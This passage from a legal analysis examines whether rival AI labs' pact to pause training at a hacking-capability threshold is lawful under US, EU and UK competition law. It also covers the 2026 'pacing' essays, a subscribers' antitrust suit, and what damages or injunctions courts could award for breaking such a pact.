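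The labs would therefore do better to argue that a common threshold improves the market. Customers can't inspect a model themselves, and more of them may buy if they know that an auditor has examined the riskiest ones. But a hacking threshold mostly protects people who aren't customers, and this argument doesn't count the benefit to them. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. Under *Professional Engineers*, however, judges leave concerns such as harm to outsiders for Congress to weigh.

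European law is stricter as written but has more room for public benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include limits on production, investment and "technical development". Article 101(2) makes a prohibited agreement automatically void. Under article 101(3), an agreement is exempt if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition. The UK's Competition Act 1998 has similar rules.

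Two decisions of the European Commission show how these rules might apply to a threshold. In 1999 it exempted an agreement in which the makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe promised to stop producing their least energy-efficient models. The Commission counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An agreement on a threshold that stops the most dangerous models resembles the washing-machine agreement, but it would be closer to the carmakers' agreement if the labs also promised not to be *more* careful than the threshold required.

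Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society count only if the people who gain them overlap substantially with the customers who pay. The labs might meet this condition, because many people both use AI systems and depend on the hospitals and banks that hackers attack.

### Illegality as a defence

Lab A can raise these rules as a defense when labs B and C sue, even if no regulator has acted. American courts treat this defense cautiously because it lets a party escape a deal it freely signed.

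In *Kelly v Kosuga* (1959), a buyer had agreed to purchase carloads of onions as part of a wider deal in which he and the seller would keep onions off the Chicago futures market to support the price. He failed to complete the purchase and argued that the deal broke the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court made him pay because a sale of onions at a fair price was a sensible transaction on its own. It did not want buyers to get other people's property for nothing, and it would accept this defence only where its judgment would itself enforce the conduct that the Act prohibits.

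In *Kaiser Steel v Mullins* (1982), Kaiser had promised in a labour agreement to pay into the miners' health and pension funds for any coal it bought from producers that did not contribute to those funds. When the funds' trustees sued for the money, Kaiser argued that the promise penalised it for buying from those producers and so restrained trade. The US Supreme Court held that a judge had to consider this defence before ordering payment, because Kaiser claimed that the payment itself was unlawful.

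A threshold pact looks much more like the agreement in *Kaiser* than the one in *Kelly*. A judge who ordered lab A to stop training would be enforcing the restriction. Asking for money instead would not solve the problem for labs B and C, since *Kaiser* was itself a claim for money. *Kelly* would help them recover lab A's share of a joint bill for building the test, because that debt does not depend on any promise to stop.

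In Europe the defence has similar force. In *Courage v Crehan* (2001), a brewer had sued a pub tenant for unpaid beer, and the EU's Court of Justice held that a party can rely on its own contract's breach of competition law. If the rest of the contract can stand without the prohibited terms, only those terms are void. Arbitration doesn't remove the issue. Under *Eco Swiss* (1999), a court in an EU country that can annul arbitration awards for breach of public policy must annul one that conflicts with article 101.

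Lab A could also cite illegality to excuse its silence during the talks, saying that its lawyers had advised it not to discuss training plans with rivals. This excuse would be reasonable if lab A had raised it in May and suggested talking through an outside lawyer, but poor if lab A first mentioned the advice after labs B and C had sued.

Lab A would still take a risk by pleading illegality, because it would be admitting that it joined the agreement. US law lets a victim of an illegal agreement recover three times its loss, and each participant is liable for the whole amount with no right to make the others contribute. Labs B and C would run the same risk by suing to enforce the agreement, because they would have to disclose it in court, where customers' lawyers could read it.

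### The pacing essays

These questions became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

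Competition law matters at the second step, since the first needs no agreement between rivals and Anthropic committed to it alone. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer continued, which is a safety threshold in the sense used here. Developers might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

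Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other labs' leaders replied within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Altman disagreed about the waiver because he did not think OpenAI needed "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and suggested that if they did not, their proposal was a bid to capture their regulators.

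Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, relied less on agreement between rivals. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its security had not improved enough by then. Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the next, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. For the rest of the industry, Amodei wanted a federal law. It would let regulators block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, and it would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor unaided. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

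Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Both of Amodei's later methods avoid section 1 if they are what they appear to be. A company that delays its own model has not made an agreement with a rival, and a company that obeys a statute has no choice. But someone who believes that the labs made a deal in September could describe Anthropic's delay as the first step in carrying out that deal. Anthropic would answer that it decided on its own to delay, to reach a higher standard of safety.

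### The subscribers' lawsuit

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in federal court in the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google broke section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. They seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of other subscribers. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

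The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' posts as acceptances. They say a later remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the agreement. Lehane said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

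They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. This is a weak inference, because careful companies ask about the law before they act. If courts accepted it, other labs would have a reason not to ask.

A section 1 agreement does not have to be a contract, as long as the companies shared a commitment to a common plan. An agreement to agree that is far too vague for labs B and C to enforce could therefore still expose all three labs to a claim like this one. But the Supreme Court requires facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour (*Bell Atlantic v Twombly*, 2007). The defendants can point out that Musk's three words commit him to nothing, and that nobody named a speed, a threshold or a date. The plaintiffs' best evidence is probably the weeks of private work, if it went beyond sharing information about threats.

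Proving a loss will also be difficult. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay the same monthly price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They concede that the slowdown has not yet affected the products. An injunction may be a more realistic aim than damages because it can be based on a threatened loss.

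The defendants' responses were due in mid-October. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and relied on an arbitration clause, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

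Four nonprofits want the opposite result. In November they asked a San Francisco state court to bar five companies, including all four *Buist* defendants, from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

### What officials say about an exemption

Most officials have rejected the idea that labs need special treatment. Mondaq carries a summary of their statements. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading labs from new competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, said there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that legitimate collaboration on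 safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. As of mid-September, no lab had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

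The two sides are partly talking about different conduct. Kanter and Woodward are right that labs can already warn one another about attacks and flaws. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a law-firm partner, likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. None of this shows that rivals may legally agree on when to stop training. For such an agreement, "no exemption is needed" may only mean that officials do not want it to happen. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were asked a version of this harder question in November: whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

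### Which designs carry the most risk

Rivals can cooperate on thresholds in several ways, and the risk rises with how much each gives up.

| Design | What the labs agree | Risk under competition law | What labs B and C could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | How to run a hacking test | Low | Use of the method, and payment of shared costs |
| Common threshold, independent decisions | The score that signals danger; each lab decides what to do | Low to moderate | Little, perhaps a promise to publish scores |
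| Separate contracts with one auditor | Each lab promises the auditor to stop when told | Moderate to high | Perhaps nothing directly; the auditor holds the promises |
| Joint pause | All stop when one model crosses the line | High; possibly illegal per se | In theory an order to stop, but illegality is a strong defence |

Shared testing is safest under competition law because each lab keeps control of its own plans. The risk is that labs learn how far ahead a rival is from its score on an unreleased model, or when it will launch from its testing calendar. Instead of sharing results with each other, the labs can reduce this risk by sending them to a body such as AISI, which could publish them after the models are released.

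A common threshold can also exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic pipe out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court held that their campaign was not immune from the Sherman Act, and noted that private standard-setting is acceptable when it rests on expert judgement and its procedures keep interested members from biasing it. If an email showed that lab B proposed a 10% threshold because it knew that lab A's model was at 25% and its own was at 6%, the proposal would look much like packing the meeting.

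Felstead analyses the auditor scheme, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, other developers pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet defined safety thresholds. If each developer signs only with the auditor, rivals make no direct promises to each other. But one developer's failed test still stops other developers' work, so a court could find an agreement between them despite the separate contracts. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that the agreement exists.

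European guidance creates the same trade-off. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, everyone has fair access to it, and nobody has to comply. But labs B and C would be suing to enforce an obligation to comply, which the last condition rules out.

The labs' own clause carries less risk than a joint pause, because one lab's high score does not stop the others and an audit can end the delay. The expert version is safer than the bare promise, which requires three competitors to bargain over a number that decides which of them slows down. An independent expert can set that number without the labs seeing one another's results. The criterion in version 2 also helps because it ties the rate to the danger of a break-in rather than to the labs' relative positions. But the restriction remains even with an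 expert, because the labs have still promised one another to obey the result.

### How far existing protections reach

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the closest US law comes to a general protection for joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the claimant's actual loss if the venture notifies the Justice Department and the FTC. Holland & Knight calls the protection partial. A joint project to build a better hacking test could qualify. A pause mostly could not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect the venture's confidential information. The Act also covers standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part in them. The planned Standards Authority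 for Frontier AI might therefore have protection that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lack.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. Such a letter would be useful for shared testing. It does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general or customers, and the department can change its position. In 2015 the department gave the IEEE, an engineering standards body, a favourable letter about its patent policy, and in 2020 it said parts of that analysis were out of date.

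General guidance has the same limit, though judges in private cases may find it persuasive, according to Mondaq. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Woodward has also considered updating a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. An update could easily cover a model's newly discovered hacking methods, but extending it to release dates or training speed would be a much larger change.

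Political support does not exempt an agreement from competition law. In *United States v Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court said that officials who knew and acquiesced could not grant immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it. Political support likewise would not protect the White House Accord's regular meetings if they moved from discussing safety practices to discussing the pace of training.

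In the United States, the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government approves as helping national defence. Officials must be in charge of the meetings. The government used this procedure in 2020 for pandemic supplies. An agreement to protect critical infrastructure from AI-driven hacking might qualify, but officials would have to conclude that nothing less restrictive would work. Australia has a more general procedure, in which its competition regulator can authorise an agreement in advance if the public benefit outweighs the harm.

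Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds, as Amodei's November proposal partly would. The labs would then be obeying the law, so lab A could no longer defend itself by calling the limit a cartel.

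## What damages and orders a court can give

If a court decides that one of the three labs broke the pact and that competition law does not excuse the breach, the usual remedy is expectation damages. These put the claimant in the position it would have been in if the lab had kept its promise. Reliance damages instead repay what the claimant spent because it trusted the promise. A court can also order specific performance or grant an injunction.

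Some breaches are much easier to remedy than others. If an expert has set the threshold at 10% and lab A keeps training its 25% model, a judge knows that lab A should have stopped and called in an auditor. But if a lab refuses to negotiate, nobody knows what honest talks would have produced, if anything.

### Damages for a deal that nobody signed

The leading case on failed talks is the Delaware Supreme Court's *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc.* (2015), the second appeal in a dispute over ST-246, SIGA's experimental smallpox drug. By late 2005 SIGA was running out of money, needed about $16 million to finish development, and had never brought a drug to market. It approached PharmAthene, another biodefence company, about working together. PharmAthene had pulled out of merger talks with SIGA in 2003, so SIGA insisted on settling the outline of a licence before discussing a merger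 again.

That outline was a term sheet dated January 2006. PharmAthene would pay $6 million in fees ($2 million of it upfront) for a worldwide exclusive licence, plus up to $10 million as the drug reached milestones and royalties of 8% to 12% of sales. SIGA would also receive half of any net margin above 20% on sales to the US government. The footer read "Non Binding Terms". But the companies then signed two binding contracts, a $3 million loan to SIGA in March and a merger agreement in June, and attached the term sheet to both. Each contract required them to negotiate a licence in good faith in accordance with the term sheet if the merger fell through.

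The drug's prospects soon improved. The day after signing the merger agreement, SIGA learned of a $5.4 million government award, and its chief financial officer wrote that it was "a damn shame we had to merge". A $16.5 million contract followed in September. In October SIGA's board ended the merger agreement, whose deadline had passed, and two weeks later the company announced that the drug had fully protected primates against smallpox in a trial. When PharmAthene asked for its licence, SIGA wanted $40 million to $45 million upfront and half the profits. SIGA's own staff valued the drug at between $3 billion and $5.6 billion. In December SIGA's lawyer wrote that if PharmAthene treated the term sheet as binding, the companies would have "nothing more to talk about", and PharmAthene sued.

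Delaware's Court of Chancery found that SIGA had acted in bad faith, and that the companies would otherwise have agreed on a licence broadly in line with the term sheet. In 2011 it refused to award a lump sum for lost profits, which it thought too speculative, and instead gave PharmAthene a share of SIGA's future profits from the drug. The Supreme Court reversed that award in 2013, in its first decision on damages for this kind of breach, according to Potter Anderson's *SIGA Tech., Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc., C.A. No. 2627 (May 24, 2013)*. It held that a party to a Type II agreement (a binding promise to negotiate) can recover expectation damages if the judge finds that the parties would have reached a final agreement had the other side not acted in bad faith. The claimant must also prove its loss with reasonable certainty.

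The trial judge then had to value a licence that never existed. PharmAthene's expert forecast ten years of sales, about 91.9 million courses of treatment at $100 each. He multiplied the expected earnings by an 84% chance that the drug would succeed, discounted them at 23.1% a year, and got $1.07 billion. The judge moved the start of sales from 2008 to 2010, roughly halved the sales to the US military, and removed all foreign sales and all repeat purchases. That left $113 million, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2015.

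The judge discounted the profits for the risk that the drug would fail. He did not discount them for the risk that the talks would fail, because once he had found that the companies would have agreed, he treated the licence as certain. The Supreme Court approved a similar distinction in what PharmAthene had to prove. PharmAthene had to prove firmly that it had lost some profit, but it could estimate the amount, and doubts that SIGA's breach had created counted against SIGA. Nobody knew what PharmAthene would have spent on development, because SIGA had kept it from running the project, so the judge resolved that doubt in PharmAthene's favour. SIGA's breach had not caused the doubt about foreign sales, so PharmAthene got nothing for them.

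Justice Valihura dissented on damages, pointing out that the trial judge had called the loss too speculative in 2011 and then changed his mind on essentially the same evidence. The one new fact was a government contract to buy the drug, which SIGA had won years after the breach. She also thought that courts normally limit claimants in these cases to reliance damages. The majority replied that such an award would have been no remedy for SIGA's bad faith. FDAnews' *Court Upholds $113M Award to PharmAthene from Siga* reported that it was unclear whether PharmAthene could collect the larger award.

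SIGA's position was much worse than a silent lab's would be, because the term sheet already contained the fees and royalties and so gave the judge a deal to value. The labs' pact lacks the one number that decides who gains. If the labs would have agreed on 10%, lab A's 25% model would have needed an audit. If they would have agreed on 40%, it would not have needed one, and labs B and C would have lost nothing through lab A's silence. A Delaware judge would therefore have to find that the labs would have agreed on a rate, and roughly what that rate would have been.

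### Wasted costs in New York and France

The New York Court of Appeals had refused lost profits in a similar claim, *Goodstein Construction v City of New York* (1992). The city had given a developer the exclusive right to negotiate for two sites in a Manhattan urban renewal area. The developer posted a $100,000 letter of credit for each site and paid for building designs and financial projections. In November 1983 the city withdrew the right because it wanted the sites for another purpose. The developer claimed about $800 million in profits from the buildings it would have built there.

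The court allowed the developer to claim the money it had spent, but not the profits. The city had promised only to negotiate and could still reject any deal, so awarding the profits would have treated the agreement to negotiate as the final contract. Even if the city had negotiated honestly, the talks might have failed. The court also applied the rule in *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), under which a party pays only for losses that both sides could have had in mind when they made the contract. City officials could not have meant to guarantee the profits on buildings that the developer would never have to construct.

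*Goodstein* differs from *SIGA* on its facts, because the city had reserved the right to end the talks at any time and a political body, the Board of Estimate, had to approve any deal. But New York judges apply the rule more widely. In 2015 one dismissed claims against Amazon for lost profits and specific performance over an alleged promise to negotiate a commercial lease, according to the Commercial Division Blog's *Damages for Breach of "Agreement to Agree"* (2015). New York State courts were still relying on *Goodstein* in 2022. The law firm McCarter & English (2023) thinks it may be impossible to prove the terms of an agreement that the parties never reached.

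French law also excludes expected profits and, in the translation in French Business Law's *Article 1112*, "the loss of opportunity to obtain such benefits". A claimant therefore cannot ask for, say, 30% of the profits on the ground that the talks had a 30% chance of success. French judges have, however, compensated parties for losing the chance to deal with somebody else, and for harm to their reputation. A lab that turned down another partner because of sham talks might claim for that lost chance.

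The labs could therefore greatly change the value of the same promise by choosing Delaware law instead of New York or French law to govern it.

### Why money fits a safety promise badly

Even the most generous of these rules compensates the claimant only for its own loss. If criminals used lab A's unaudited model to shut down a hospital, labs B and C would have lost nothing, and the hospital did not sign the pact.

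Under the UK's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term of a contract if the contract says so, or if the term purports to benefit them and nothing in the contract shows that the parties did not intend them to enforce it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. American courts similarly let intended beneficiaries enforce a contract, but not people who would merely happen to gain from it. Version 2 of the labs' clause mentions break-ins to company networks, so a hacked company could argue that it belongs to a class the labs meant to protect. The labs' lawyers would probably exclude such claims, as commercial lawyers often do. Even without an exclusion, the company would have to prove that an audit would have prevented the attack.

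A rival's own loss is also hard to prove. If lab A skips a required audit and launches a better model eight weeks early, lab B has to show which customers left because of the early launch rather than price or some other feature. Lab B also can't simply claim the cost of its own audits and pauses, because the breach didn't cause those costs. Lab B would have paid them even if lab A had kept its promise.

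English courts can sometimes award damages for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager failed to give one of fifty finalists in a beauty contest a reasonable opportunity to attend the last selection for twelve acting jobs. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100, although she might have won nothing. Labs B and C could similarly argue that lab A deprived them of a chance of a common threshold. But their chance depended on lab A itself, whereas the finalist's depended on judges who had no reason to refuse her. English courts often assume that a party in breach would otherwise have performed in the way least burdensome to it. For lab A, that would mean attending the talks and honestly refusing to agree.

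Remoteness is a smaller obstacle in a claim between labs than it was in *Goodstein*. In English law the loss must have been "not unlikely" when the parties made the contract. Every frontier developer knows that a rival with a head start takes customers, so ordinary lost sales would pass this test. A claim that lab A's extra eight weeks let it dominate the industry would be much less likely to pass.

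Labs B and C might instead claim the price that lab A would have had to pay them for permission to train, which English lawyers call negotiating damages. The UK Supreme Court limited this remedy in *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018). Karen Morris-Garner had received £3.15 million for her half of a business that supported young people leaving care, and had promised not to compete with it for three years. A company she had secretly set up then competed with the business, and she and her co-owner later sold that company for £12.8 million. According to the judgment, the business's accountant put its loss at between £3.4 million and £4.6 million. The lower courts had allowed the business to claim a notional fee for releasing her from the promise, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for the judge to measure the actual loss.

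The justices accepted that a release fee can be the right measure of damages when the broken promise protected a valuable asset, such as land or intellectual property. Stewarts' *Negotiating damages* explains that difficulty in proving ordinary loss is not a sufficient reason to award one. Courts will take away the profits of a breach only in exceptional cases. A promise to stop at a threshold looks more like a promise not to compete than like a property right, so labs B and C would probably have to prove their lost profits.

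A court that had the power to grant an injunction when the claim began may award damages instead, and it can measure them by what the claimant might reasonably have demanded for relaxing the promise. Labs B and C should therefore sue while lab A is still training, even if they expect the judge to refuse to stop the training.

### What it would cost lab C to refuse

The amounts are easier to judge with numbers. For this calculation the roles change, so that lab A behaves well and lab C does not. The pact contains an express promise to negotiate in good faith until 30 June 2027. On 5 May lab A pauses its 25% model for eight weeks so that the labs can settle a rate before it trains further. Lab C refuses every meeting. The following figures are invented:

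- Lab A's idle computers cost it $5 million a week, after it has moved what work it can onto them. It has also spent $2 million on lawyers and joint testing.
- A common threshold would have been worth $300 million to lab A, mainly because lab C would also have had to stop for audits. Honest talks had a 30% chance of producing one.
- Refusing is worth $200 million to lab C, because each week of lab A's pause brings it $25 million in extra profit.
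- Lab A has a 60% chance of proving bad faith in court.

Suppose the pact also sets liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance for a breach, at $30 million for each week a lab is absent from the scheduled meetings. Lab A could then prove its claim with the attendance record alone, so its chance of winning rises to 90%.

| Remedy | Award if lab A wins | Chance of winning | Expected cost to lab C |
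|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance damages | (8 × $5m) + $2m = $42m | 60% | $25m |
| Expectation damages, discounted | 30% × $300m = $90m | 60% | $54m |
| Liquidated damages | 8 × $30m = $240m | 90% | $216m |

Lab C gains $200 million by refusing, so only the liquidated damages would deter it, and only barely. A breach is profitable when the gain exceeds the award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To deter lab C, the award would have to exceed about $333 million if that chance is 60%, but only about $222 million if it is 90%. A promise whose breach is easy to prove therefore deters better than a vaguely worded promise with the same damages.

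The reliance figure may be too high. Lab C would argue that the pact did not require lab A to pause, so leaving the computers idle was lab A's own choice. It could also argue that lab A would have paid for them even if honest talks had failed. If a court agreed, lab A would recover only the $2 million.

The discounted expectation figure follows the English approach to a lost chance, although English judges would probably not enforce the promise to negotiate. A Delaware judge would ask whether the labs would have agreed. If the chance was 30%, the answer should be no, and lab A would recover only its wasted costs. If the evidence showed a 70% chance, lab A could recover the whole $300 million. But if lab A had a 60% chance of proving bad faith, lab C would expect to pay only $180 million, which is less than its gain.

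Courts also refuse to enforce a fixed sum that amounts to a penalty, which in England means a sum out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance. Lab C would argue that $240 million is far too much, because lab A lost only a 30% chance of something worth $300 million. Lab A would answer that it had a legitimate interest in the common limit itself. That answer is stronger in England than in the United States, where judges usually compare the sum with the loss the parties could have expected. If an eight-week lead were worth $1 billion to lab C, the sum would have to exceed $1.1 billion to deter a breach, and few judges would accept that on these figures.

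None of these awards covers the danger to the public. If lab C's unaudited model added a 1% chance of an attack costing hospitals and banks $20 billion, the expected harm would be another $200 million that lab C would not have to pay for.

### Bridge's remedies problem

John Bridge, writing as a law student, found the same weakness in the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under the clause, an AI developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extreme, for instance more than 1% of the world's economic output. Bridge asked what an English court would do if the developer broke the promise just before the windfall arrived.

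He expects damages to be far too small. Judges weigh hypothetical losses by how likely they are, but ignore chances that amount to "remote speculation". A claim that one company is about to earn more than 1% of world output would sound outlandish until it came true, and the best evidence for it would be in the developer's own files. A developer about to earn a windfall could then keep its promise and certainly pay, say, 10% of its excess profits, or break it and face a smaller chance of paying at most that amount plus legal fees. Economists call breaking a contract "efficient breach" when paying damages costs less than keeping it.

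Bridge thinks specific performance would often fail as well. English courts won't order it for a promise that is purely a gift, and they may regard money as an adequate remedy for a promise to pay money. They also won't order a developer to break a contract with an innocent third party, so a developer could sell its most promising technology to a company that hasn't signed the clause. However, Bridge notes that courts can act against a sham company set up to avoid an order.

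He proposes several repairs:

- Experts chosen in advance would calculate the damages, so that the result did not depend on a sceptical judge.
- Both sides would declare in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, which would stop the developer from arguing the opposite later.
- The recipient would give something in return, so that the promise was not a gift.
- The contract would name specific performance as the main remedy.
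- The developer would promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, because courts more readily order the transfer of something that the claimant can't buy elsewhere.

Bridge acknowledges weaknesses in these ideas. The developer would push for experts who doubt that AI will advance quickly, and would know more about its own progress than any of them. He thinks a court would more likely than not strike down the declaration about remote speculation as a penalty. He also doubts that a court would feel bound by a clause naming specific performance, but would include it because it might influence a hesitant judge or discourage the developer. He recommends having an experienced barrister check his analysis, and advises supporters of the Windfall Clause to become much less confident in it.

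His point about incentives applies to a threshold pact with little change, as lab C's calculation shows. Disbelief is a smaller problem, because labs can run the hacking test and show a judge the score, whereas nobody can test for a future windfall. The labs have also exchanged promises, so their promises are not gifts. And a promise to stop is a better basis for a court order than a promise to pay. But lab A could still sell its half-trained model to a company outside the pact, so labs B and C would need a term that forbids the sale in order to ask a court to stop it in time.

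### Orders to negotiate and orders to stop

No court will order the labs to agree on a threshold. A judge would have to either choose the threshold, which courts refuse to do under a bare promise to agree, or punish lab A for honestly refusing every proposal. A court could conceivably order the labs only to negotiate, but the Delaware trial judge in *SIGA* declined to do so because he would have had to keep checking whether the companies were bargaining in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court never needed to decide whether he was right.

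The leading English authority on court supervision of orders is *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997). Argyll had closed a loss-making Safeway supermarket in a Sheffield shopping centre, although its lease required it to keep the shop open during normal trading hours and had 19 years left to run. The Court of Appeal ordered it to reopen, but the House of Lords reversed. Lord Hoffmann said an order to run a business could lead to an endless series of applications to the court, each with a threat of punishment for contempt. He also thought the order might cost Argyll far more than its breach had cost the landlord. He distinguished orders to carry on an activity from orders to achieve a result, because a judge can inspect a finished result once.

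A court could much more readily order a party to achieve a result, such as letting AISI test a particular model by 31 March, than to carry on an activity, such as negotiating in good faith or maintaining adequate safety controls.

An order *not* to do something is even easier to get. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the singer Johanna Wagner had promised to perform at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre for three months and nowhere else without his consent. When she agreed to sing for a rival, the court would not force her to sing for Lumley, but it forbade her to sing for the rival. In *Doherty v Allman* (1878), Lord Cairns said that a court will normally hold a party to an express promise not to do a particular thing, without weighing the convenience. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2011, when it stopped the jockey Kieren Fallon from riding a rival owner's horse in the Derby.

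A judge could therefore order lab A not to continue training any model that has scored above 10% on the agreed test until an auditor has reported. The order must state a fixed rate, because a person who disobeys an injunction can face fines or prison and must know exactly what it forbids. Version 3 of the labs' clause sets that rate once the expert has decided, but version 1 never sets one. The court would still depend on lab A to test honestly, since the lab sees its own scores first. The order should also require the lab to keep its training records and test results and give them to a neutral expert.

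The difficulty of proving loss helps labs B and C when they ask for an order. Courts prefer damages when money would be an adequate remedy, and a claimant who cannot show what a lost audit is worth has a good argument that money is inadequate. Under *eBay v MercExchange* (2006), American judges must also consider the public interest before granting an injunction, so the danger to hospitals can count in favour of an order even though it adds nothing to the damages. Lab A could reply that its customers depend on the new model or that a delay would help foreign competitors, and a judge might be persuaded.

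Lab A may finish training long before a trial, so labs B and C would ask for an interim injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. Under the English test from *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), they must show that there is a serious question to try. The judge then asks whether damages would be adequate for either side and where the balance of convenience lies. If a temporary order would in effect settle the dispute, the judge also looks more closely at who is likely to win. A dispute about a training run may concern only eight weeks, so a temporary order could settle it, and labs B and C would have to show a strong case.

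They would also have to promise to compensate lab A if the court later decided that it had been wrong to stop the training. American courts usually ask for a bond for the same purpose. If the delay costs lab A $25 million a week and the trial is a year away, labs B and C would be risking $1.3 billion. They could reduce that risk by asking for an early trial, or for an order that stops only the model's release. Such an order would cost lab A less, but lab A could still finish the model and use it internally, including for research on its next one.

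The labs could avoid part of this problem by agreeing to a temporary 20% limit during the talks, which a court could enforce like a lock-out agreement. If lab A trained its 25% model in May, labs B and C could ask a judge to enforce the 20% limit at once, without proving anything about the state of the negotiations.

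## Two industry pacts whose open terms were enforced

Two groups of companies outside AI have signed promises that left terms open, as the labs' pact does. Technology companies promised to license their patents on fair terms without naming a royalty, and clothing brands promised to make their suppliers' factories safe before anyone knew what repairs were needed. Companies in both groups paid millions of dollars after claimants accused them of breaking these promises.

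### A promise to license with no price

A technical standard such as 4G or Wi-Fi lets devices from different makers work together. The companies that write a standard often build their own patented inventions into it. Once the standard is in use, a maker that needs one of those patents can't design around it, so the owner could demand far more than the invention was worth beforehand, which lawyers call hold-up.

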